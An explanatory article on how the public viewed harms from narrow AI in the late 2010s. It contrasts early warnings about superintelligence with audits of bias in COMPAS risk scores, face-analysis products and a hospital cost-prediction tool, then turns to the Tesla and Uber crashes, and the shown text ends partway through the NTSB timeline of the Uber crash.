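# Public perception of harms from narrow AI in the late 2010s

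## Narrow AI and the two worries about it

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as scoring loan applicants, recognising faces or playing poker. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle most intellectual tasks a person can. Only narrow AI existed in the late 2010s. People had two different worries about AI. One was that AGI, or something beyond it, might one day escape human control. The other was that narrow systems were already hurting people.

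The distinction between narrow and general AI was standard by 2016, when the Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report classed translation, image recognition, self-driving vehicles and strategic games as narrow AI, described a "broad chasm" between these and general AI, and considered human-level machines very unlikely within twenty years. Kelly's magazine feature *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* (2018) illustrated the limits of narrow AI with Libratus, a program that won $1.7 million in chips from four top poker professionals over 20 days. Libratus could play only one opponent at a time, and its developers would have had to rework the algorithm to add a third player.

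The leading systems of 2026 are no longer narrow in this sense. A single general-purpose model can write software, work through mathematics and describe photographs, though its developers did not build it specifically for any of these tasks. The Council had thought it infeasible to extend a single narrow solution to general competence. That judgement now looks wrong, because developers got much of this breadth by training very large networks on one task, predicting the next piece of a text, and then refining the result. Single-purpose scores and face matchers are still in use, however, and fail in much the same ways as before.

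### How old records become a score

Most of the systems in dispute used machine learning, a statistical method that derives a rule from past cases instead of relying on people to write it. In an example from the Council, a company wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. Its engineers collect old log-in attempts, each with a label (fraudulent or honest) known from hindsight. They set some aside as a test set and use the rest for training. They choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and an objective function, which measures how closely the formula's outputs match the known labels and usually also rewards simplicity. Training software then adjusts the numbers until the match is good. The finished model gives each new log-in a score, such as 0.83, and someone at the company decides how high a score must be to block the user. A lower cut-off catches more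 fraud but also locks out more honest customers.

This procedure does not check whether the old labels were right, or whether they measured what people cared about. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and it improves when she adds photographs of women to the training data. The other has a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it marks women down. Adding more women to the training data changes nothing, because the ratings themselves were skewed.

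A rating of this kind is a proxy for ability, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place. Arrests are likewise used as a proxy for crime, and painkiller prescriptions as a proxy for pain. Errors in a proxy are hard to catch by testing the model. The test set contains the same skewed ratings as the training set, so a model that reproduces the skew will do well on the test.

Even accurate records can lead a model to make more mistakes about some groups than others. The Council retold an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, about a model that looks for false names on an online service. Across the whole population, a first name that nobody else has is a decent sign of a fake. But the model will wrongly flag members of a small ethnic group with its own names far more often than other people, because there are few of them. This can happen without any programmer intending it, and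 the Council listed as a common misconception the belief that an algorithm is biased only if its makers are.

By the middle of the decade, institutions were relying on such systems for important decisions. Some American judges consulted risk scores, which estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending, when setting bail or sentences. Police forces used face recognition, and some used software to forecast where crime would happen. Employers used programs to help sift résumés, and lenders used them to help decide on loans. Social media, shopping and streaming sites used recommendation systems to choose what to show people next. Carmakers sold driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road.

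Many users would not have called any of this AI. Kelly quoted John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Critics also used the term loosely, and some of the scores they attacked as AI were close to ordinary statistics. A person who told a pollster at the time that AI was worrying may therefore have been thinking of a film robot, and may never have connected the term with a refused loan.

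### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Three famous men, none of them an AI researcher, gave the first worry much of its publicity. Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He also called for international regulation, according to *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014), and named AI as the "biggest existential threat". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Musk was answering an audience question and offered the remark as a guess, adding "it's probably that", but retellings made it sound more certain. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quoted those words under a headline that omitted the qualification.

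The physicist Stephen Hawking followed on 2 December, in an interview about an upgrade to the software he used to speak. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he called the "primitive forms" of AI that already existed very useful, but warned that full AI could redesign itself at an ever faster rate and might "spell the end of the human race". The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, maker of the chat program Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

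During a question-and-answer session on Reddit in late January 2015, a user asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes him as being "in the camp that is concerned". But he expected machines to first spend a few decades doing many jobs without being superintelligent, which he said "should be positive if we manage it well".

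Hawking, Gates and Musk all described narrow AI as benign. Hawking found it useful, Gates thought it manageable, and Musk, whom Quartz also quoted, expected AI to help most with drudgery. They saw the danger in what might come after it, an assumption that critics would soon attack.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The text is mild, with no mention of extinction, and the signatories asked only for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hawking and Musk as well as the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and much of the academic field.

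*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research agenda behind the letter, starting with short-term problems: unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and ways to prove that software does what its designers intended. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that long-term work is justified if there is a non-negligible chance of building AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The short-term list has no heading for biased scores or discriminatory decisions, and it mentions race in connection with incomes.

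### The rival message

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, made the other side's case most memorably. He argued that the trouble with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", not that they might get too smart and take over. The remark appears in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* and in an April 2015 notice from his department, UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). His colleague Weld agreed that people greatly exaggerated the danger of a machine takeover, but he had also signed the open letter. These positions were consistent, since signing the letter required agreeing with very little, but they show that the two camps were not clearly divided.

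Warnings about harms from narrow AI became more forceful in 2016. In May the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of racial disparities in criminal risk scores. In June the researcher Kate Crawford wrote an essay for the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, in which she described warnings about superintelligence as "hand-wringing" and a "distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples of these problems were sexism and racism built into the software that categorises people. The claim that talk of speculative dangers distracts from harms already happening became a regular part of the debate.

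In October she returned to the subject in *Nature* with the law professor Ryan Calo. Crawford and Calo (2016) complained that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate while hospitals, courts, lenders and employers adopted relatively untested systems, with no agreed method for assessing their effects on people over time. They granted that AI would not necessarily decide worse than humans do. They also quoted Domingos with approval, though his diagnosis differs from theirs. Better engineering should cure the stupidity he describes, but if a system reproduces unequal treatment, a more capable model may only do so more faithfully, as with the skewed job ratings above.

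The Council, whose report came out the same week, largely sided with the critics on priorities. It advised that concern about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", arguing that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding some longer-term research. By 2018 first-hand accounts of failure were reaching general readers. In *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (New York Times, 2018), Joy Buolamwini recalled putting on a white mask so that face-detection software would register her.

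| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2014 | Musk speaks of "summoning the demon" at MIT |
| 2 December 2014 | The BBC broadcasts Hawking's warning |
| 11 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the open letter |
| 15 January 2015 | Musk announces $10 million for research grants in support of it |
| Late January 2015 | Gates declares himself concerned about superintelligence |
| 30 April 2015 | Domingos's "too stupid" remark appears in his department's news |
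| Mid-2015 | Google's photo software labels Black people as gorillas |
| 23 May 2016 | ProPublica publishes its investigation of risk scores |
| June 2016 | Crawford calls fear of superintelligence a distraction |
| 12–13 October 2016 | The White House report and the *Nature* comment appear |
| January 2017 | A Future of Life Institute conference at Asilomar, California, produces 23 principles for AI |
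| March 2018 | An Uber test car in self-driving mode kills a pedestrian in Arizona |
| June 2018 | Buolamwini's article appears |
| October 2019 | Researchers report in *Science* that software used by US hospitals understated Black patients' needs |

Writers at the time often called the two worries "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that these labels conflated four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Two narrower terms avoid some of this confusion. A present-day harm is damage that a system in use or on trial has already done to identifiable people or groups. A speculative danger is a harm that nobody had observed when people discussed it and that depended on more capable AI. "Speculative" does not mean unlikely, and neither term indicates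 severity, since a present-day harm can be a death.

Some worries fit neither term. Mass unemployment was a forecast, but it did not require AGI. Prunkl and Whittlestone raised another such worry, that existing scoring systems might entrench inequality for generations. They suspected that researchers neglected these questions because neither camp saw them as its responsibility.

### Three meanings of "public perception"

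Statements about how the public saw AI in these years can be based on newspaper coverage, polls, or experts' assumptions about what the public believed, and writers easily confuse the three. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) used the New York Times as a "proxy for public opinion" rather than surveying the public. They collected more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from thirty years of the newspaper and paid online workers to label the hopes and fears in each. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s as a share of AI articles, but from a small base, with only 231 mentions over the thirty years.

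The workers chose from a fixed list of seven concerns, which included lost jobs, military uses, loss of control and machines without ethics, but not biased or unfair decisions. They would have had to put an article about a biased risk score under another concern or none, so the study is a poor guide to how much the paper's readers heard about present-day harms.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and grouped their feelings about AI under the four words of its title. The mix of feelings differed between countries. The word "worrying" doesn't specify what people worry about, so a poll is much more informative if it includes that question.

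Experts disagreed about what worried the public. Domingos assumed in his famous line that people worry about computers getting too smart. Barack Obama, in a 2016 interview quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, thought that most people were not spending much time on the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence, but were wondering whether a machine would take their job. Counting newspaper articles cannot settle which man was closer to the truth, since many readers enjoy stories about robot takeover without worrying about it.

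## Audits of systems in use

An audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs across groups of people, often by outsiders who cannot see the code. Three audits gave the strongest support to the claim that AI was already causing harm. Reporters tested a criminal risk score in 2016, two computer scientists tested commercial face-analysis software in 2018, and health researchers and economists tested a hospital program in 2019. All three audits found large differences between groups, and each time a company defended its product by citing a different measurement from the one used in the audit.

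### COMPAS: one score, two kinds of fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk-scoring program that the company Northpointe sold to American courts and probation services. In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answered its questionnaire. The software turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

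Few people had checked criminal risk scores for racial bias. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed the research on 19 risk tools, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on this. A newer study of 34,000 federal offenders had found higher average scores for Black offenders on a different tool but did not attribute the difference to bias.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters built their own dataset. Through a public records request, they got the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 who had been scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in just under 4% of a sample they checked. They counted people as reoffenders if police booked them into jail for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and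 some minor offences. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
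| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

The figures in the third and fourth rows caused the scandal. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have been labeled lower risk. After ProPublica's reporters adjusted for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. The separate score for violent crime predicted poorly for everyone. *Machine Bias*, the story that made the findings famous, reported that only 20% of the people the score flagged went on to commit a violent crime.

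Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its case rests on the last row of the table. Among people with a medium or high score, nearly the same share of each group reoffended, a property statisticians call predictive parity. A judge could therefore read a score the same way whatever the defendant's race. Calibration, a closely related property, requires the same match at every level of the score, and other researchers found that COMPAS was at least approximately calibrated too.

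Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could not both have had their way. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties the disputed quantities together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who were not flagged.

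The equation follows from counting. In a made-up example, 500 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, and a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. The score misses 40% of the reoffenders, so it flags the other 300. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it must flag 500 people, including 200 who will not reoffend. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 40%.

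In another group of 1,000 people, only 400 will reoffend, and the PPV and FNR are the same as before. The score flags 240 of the reoffenders and, because the PPV is unchanged, 160 other people. Those 160 are about 27% of the group's 600 non-reoffenders. The lower reoffending rate alone has reduced the false positive rate by a third.

In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white ones. This gap was wider than in the example because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Changing the cut-off does not remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged, and Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cut-off where predictive parity held.

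Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores with no cut-off. They set three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, people who do not go on to reoffend should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases is close to true. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by intuition.

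Mathematics cannot settle which condition to give up. The argument for equal error rates is strongest when a high score brings punishment. Chouldechova considered a hypothetical policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone who scores above the cut-off. If the sentence were a year longer, ProPublica's error rates would mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended served, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended either. The argument is weaker when a high score brings help, such as closer support after release, and she left such uses out of her analysis. In favor of calibration, Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that if a score is not calibrated within groups, the same number means different risks for different groups, which gives its users a reason to take race into account.

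Northpointe's defence is sound within limits, but it depends on how one counts reoffending. Both the company and the reporters used new arrests or charges, which are a proxy for crime. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how much crime Black defendants commit. The Broward records cannot show how much of the gap comes from policing.

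COMPAS also failed Northpointe's own test for women. According to ProPublica, 61.2% of the men it rated high risk reoffended, compared with 47.5% of the women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in the reporters' data. They had meant to include only people whom they could follow for two full years, but they applied that rule only to non-reoffenders. ProPublica's file therefore contained too many reoffenders, which inflated the share of flagged people who reoffended. The paper puts the true two-year reoffending rate at 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in the file. The disparity in error rates that made the story famous remained after the correction, because the mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people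 who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only from those who did.

Courts kept using the scores. In July 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing as long as they also received written warnings, including one about minority defendants. In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that people recruited online, who saw only a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. The company, by then renamed equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study wrongly described the risk model as using 137 inputs, when most of these measured a person's needs and did not enter the risk score. It also objected to the lack of an independent validation sample. Neither objection addresses the comparison with the online recruits. If laypeople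 can match the score, it is hard to see what a county gains by paying for it.

The numbers are more than a decade old and come from one county and one version of one product. The same trade-off would apply to a score from the best model of 2026, wherever groups differ in how often the outcome occurs and prediction is imperfect. The reporters did not measure, in 2016 or afterwards, whether the scores changed anyone's bail. Their data covered scores and later arrests, not how judges used the scores, and a judge may have ignored a score of 9 or jailed a defendant who scored 2.

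### Gender Shades and the bans on face recognition

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, followed up on her experience with the white mask in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). The study first measured the makeup of the photo collections that developers used to test their products. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one well-known collection and 86.2% of another, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first. A product could have failed on every darker-skinned woman in that collection and still had an accuracy above 95%.

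Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because many of the members were women. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the rest darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a face as male or female.

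Overall, the three products were right on 88% to 94% of the faces. Their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the set but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors.

The portraits from the European parliaments were generally sharper than those from the African ones, so poor photographs might have explained the errors. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, since its portraits were of consistent quality and its parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They did not claim that skin colour alone was the cause, since face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies'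 training photographs might also have contributed.

The two researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to see what had changed, and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
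|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | – | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | – | – | 31.4% |

IBM had released a new version within 66 days, and the other two named companies within about 190. Such quick improvement is evidence against the idea that dark skin is simply too difficult to photograph. It is weaker evidence that public shaming works, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and the named companies may have improved mainly on this kind of portrait. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women, because the company counted only answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

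Amazon, which was by then promoting Rekognition to police, disputed the findings. In January 2019 Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud division, set out its objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that labelling a face as male or female is facial analysis, whereas police use facial recognition, which looks for a match between two faces and relies on different technology. He also objected that the researchers had tested an old version and had not stated a confidence threshold, though Amazon recommended 99% for police work. Amazon had tested the latest version on more than 12,000 photographs of people from six ethnic groups and reported no significant difference in how accurately it labelled gender. The company had also compared parliamentary portraits with a collection of a million faces and reported no false matches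 at the 99% threshold.

The point about analysis and recognition is correct, and much of the press had missed it. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, complained in *Note to Press* (2019) that virtually all coverage confused the two. But a gap in one task is a good reason to check the other. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, where the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, many of them produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The size of the gap depended heavily on the algorithm. NIST did not test Amazon's Rekognition, which ran only on the company's own servers, because it needed software it could install. The results therefore don't show whether Rekognition had a similar gap.

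The recommended threshold was a weaker defence because police departments could set their own. Make Tech Easier reported that researchers who sided with the auditors had replied that there were no "required standards" to keep police from using Rekognition in ways that infringed civil liberties.

While this argument was still going on, San Francisco became the first American city to forbid its police and other departments to use face recognition, in May 2019. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed that summer. Campaigners cited the audits, as did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco's ordinance also gave the threat of continuous government monitoring as a reason for its ban. A more accurate system would make such monitoring easier, so the bans were not simply a response to error rates.

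In June 2020, during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition business, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. Amazon later made its pause indefinite. Virginia and New Orleans, which had restricted police use after the first wave of local bans, loosened their rules in 2022. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searching for missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

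The companies have long since replaced the versions tested in 2017, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that guesses gender. The 34.7% figure is a 2017 error rate for guessing gender, not a current error rate for face recognition. The practice of reporting accuracy separately for each group has continued.

### A health score that predicted spending

The third audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), went deeper because Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the program's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict, and the patients' medical records. ProPublica had only scores and arrest records, and the *Gender Shades* team had only labels for photographs.

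American hospitals used the program to choose patients for high-risk care management, which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complicated illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

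At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. Around the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

The problem came from the label that the program's developers chose. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, and they used the next year's medical spending as a proxy. The program did not use race as an input. Sicker patients generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though all of them had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that distrust and doctors' own prejudices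 also reduce the care that Black patients receive. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the effects of these barriers and prejudices in its scores.

The health program was almost perfectly calibrated for spending, and calibration is the property that Northpointe's defenders had found in COMPAS. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and there was no meaningful gap at other scores. But the hospital needed to find illness, so calibration for spending did not show that the program was fair. The researchers could check spending against illness because they had blood tests and diagnoses. Nobody can do the same check on COMPAS, because there is no equivalent record of the crimes that Broward County's defendants committed without being caught.

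To test how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The loss of accuracy in identifying high-cost patients was small. The top group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model.

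News reports more often quoted the estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation measures the size of the distortion well, but the experiment with new labels better indicates what a hospital could achieve by replacing its model.

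Obermeyer and colleagues also checked whether doctors made up for the program's errors, and found that they did slightly. Of the patients who entered the scheme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest people at each score. Human review, the safeguard that companies and officials most often offer, therefore achieved about a tenth of the possible increase.

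The paper did not name the product, but reporters soon identified it as Impact Pro, from the Optum division of the insurer UnitedHealth. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive, demanding that it show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology, which quoted the letter. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quoted the regulators as saying that the algorithm "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients". UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model to be highly predictive of cost. The researchers had confirmed this, and they attributed the bias to the algorithm's predicting cost rather than health needs.

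Predicting cost was an understandable choice, since the scheme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries, when it compared ten leading programs, judged them all by how well they predicted spending. The manufacturer was more helpful than its public statement suggests. It repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. With a revised model that predicted both health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower.

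That result came from an experiment and doesn't show what hospitals later installed. The finding itself has held up well, and writers on more capable AI have since used it as an example of a system that optimizes for the wrong target. A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule gave American health providers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools. Compliance is hard to judge because few outsiders have had the kind of access these researchers had.

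### From unequal outputs to harm

Each of these audits proved that a system's outputs differed between groups, and the findings held up when critics checked them. Showing that the difference hurt anyone requires more evidence, and some audits come closer to that than others. The hospital audit comes closest, because a score above the cutoff led directly to an offer of help and the researchers could see who got it, but they did not track whether the patients who missed out became sicker. *Gender Shades* is the furthest from showing harm. The members of parliament lost nothing when a program got their sex wrong, so the case for harm depends on what similar software might do if police used it.

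*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) separates whether a model is fair from whether the decisions are just, a distinction that applies to scores like COMPAS. It notes that there may be no formal decision process to examine when a score only informs a person. An auditor can recompute a false positive rate from a spreadsheet, but finding out what a judge would have done without the score requires a comparison, such as with similar defendants in courts that do not use one.

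These three audits also didn't measure the bias in unaided human judgement, such as that of the doctors the hospital relied on before it had a program. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist, told *Nature* in 2019 that his team had compared algorithms with human decisions in public health, criminal justice and education, and had found the algorithms biased "but less so than the people". His analyses were unpublished, so they deserve less weight than the audits, but if he was right, withdrawing a biased score could leave the people it harms worse off. Unlike a prejudiced doctor, a widely sold program repeats the same mistake in every hospital that buys it, but it can also be retrained faster than a doctor.

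Comparing error rates cannot address some objections to AI systems. In a February 2020 *Nature* essay, which Stoyanovich and Wood assigned to students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argued that researchers need causal models to trace how one decision affects a person's later chances. They added that a more accurate system for predicting crime would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about policing. Similarly, a face-recognition system with identical error rates for every group would pass the kind of audit described here, but a resident of San Francisco could still object to being recognised on the way to a protest.

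## Reports of single failures

An audit needs thousands of cases, but people can understand a fatal crash or a racist chatbot without a table of error rates. Journalists and campaigners repeatedly cited the same dozen or so cases. A single case can prove that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. First reports also often gave the software a different share of the blame than investigators did later. The best-known cases fall into five types.

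| Type of failure | Cases | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Physical accident | Tesla Autopilot, 2016; Uber test car, 2018 | One death in each |
| System corrupted by users or poor data | Google Photos, 2015; Microsoft's Tay, 2016; Amazon's hiring tool, 2014–2017 | Racist insults; no identified applicant who lost a job |
| Bad advice | IBM's Watson for Oncology, 2018 | No known injured patient |
| Automated government decision | Michigan's MiDAS, 2013–2015; Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | About 44,000 false findings of fraud; unlawful debts against some 433,000 people |
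| Recommendation feed | YouTube, from 2018 | Disputed |

Biased scores such as COMPAS would make a sixth type, but it usually takes an audit to find them.

### Two deaths on the road

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla travelling at 74 miles per hour. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip from the car's data in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

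Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them, but he could restart the sequence each time by touching the wheel. His last action, nearly two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed. Each driver could have had up to ten seconds to see the other. The car did not brake, because Tesla had not designed either Autopilot or the automatic emergency brakes to recognise crossing traffic. Other carmakers' emergency brakes had the same limit.

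The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, found no defect, since the systems had performed as designed. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's overreliance on automation, but also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown stop paying attention for so long. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, yet the software allowed it at up to 90 miles per hour on this road, which had side turnings. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the system "gave far too much leeway to the driver", Good Morning America reported.

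The NTSB had the stronger case in this disagreement, because a product can work as designed and still invite predictable misuse. Tesla itself shortened the time before warnings in September 2016 and began locking drivers out of Autopilot after three warnings. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, and in August 2025 a Miami jury held the company partly responsible for a death in a 2019 Autopilot crash.

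Tesla had announced Brown's death as the first in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot driving, compared with one death per 94 million miles on American roads. One death is too few to support that comparison, because by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 23 million miles and one per 5 billion. Tesla was also comparing new cars, driven mostly on highways, with all vehicles on all roads, including motorcycles.

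The second death led to a much more detailed account of a machine's errors. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Soon afterwards, Tempe's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a human or the automated system was driving. Investigators later found that the street lighting was good enough and that the operator had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds.

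Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It assigned each object to a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path from the class and from its earlier positions. But whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded those earlier positions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

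| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclasses her as "other" and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclasses her as a vehicle, still stationary |
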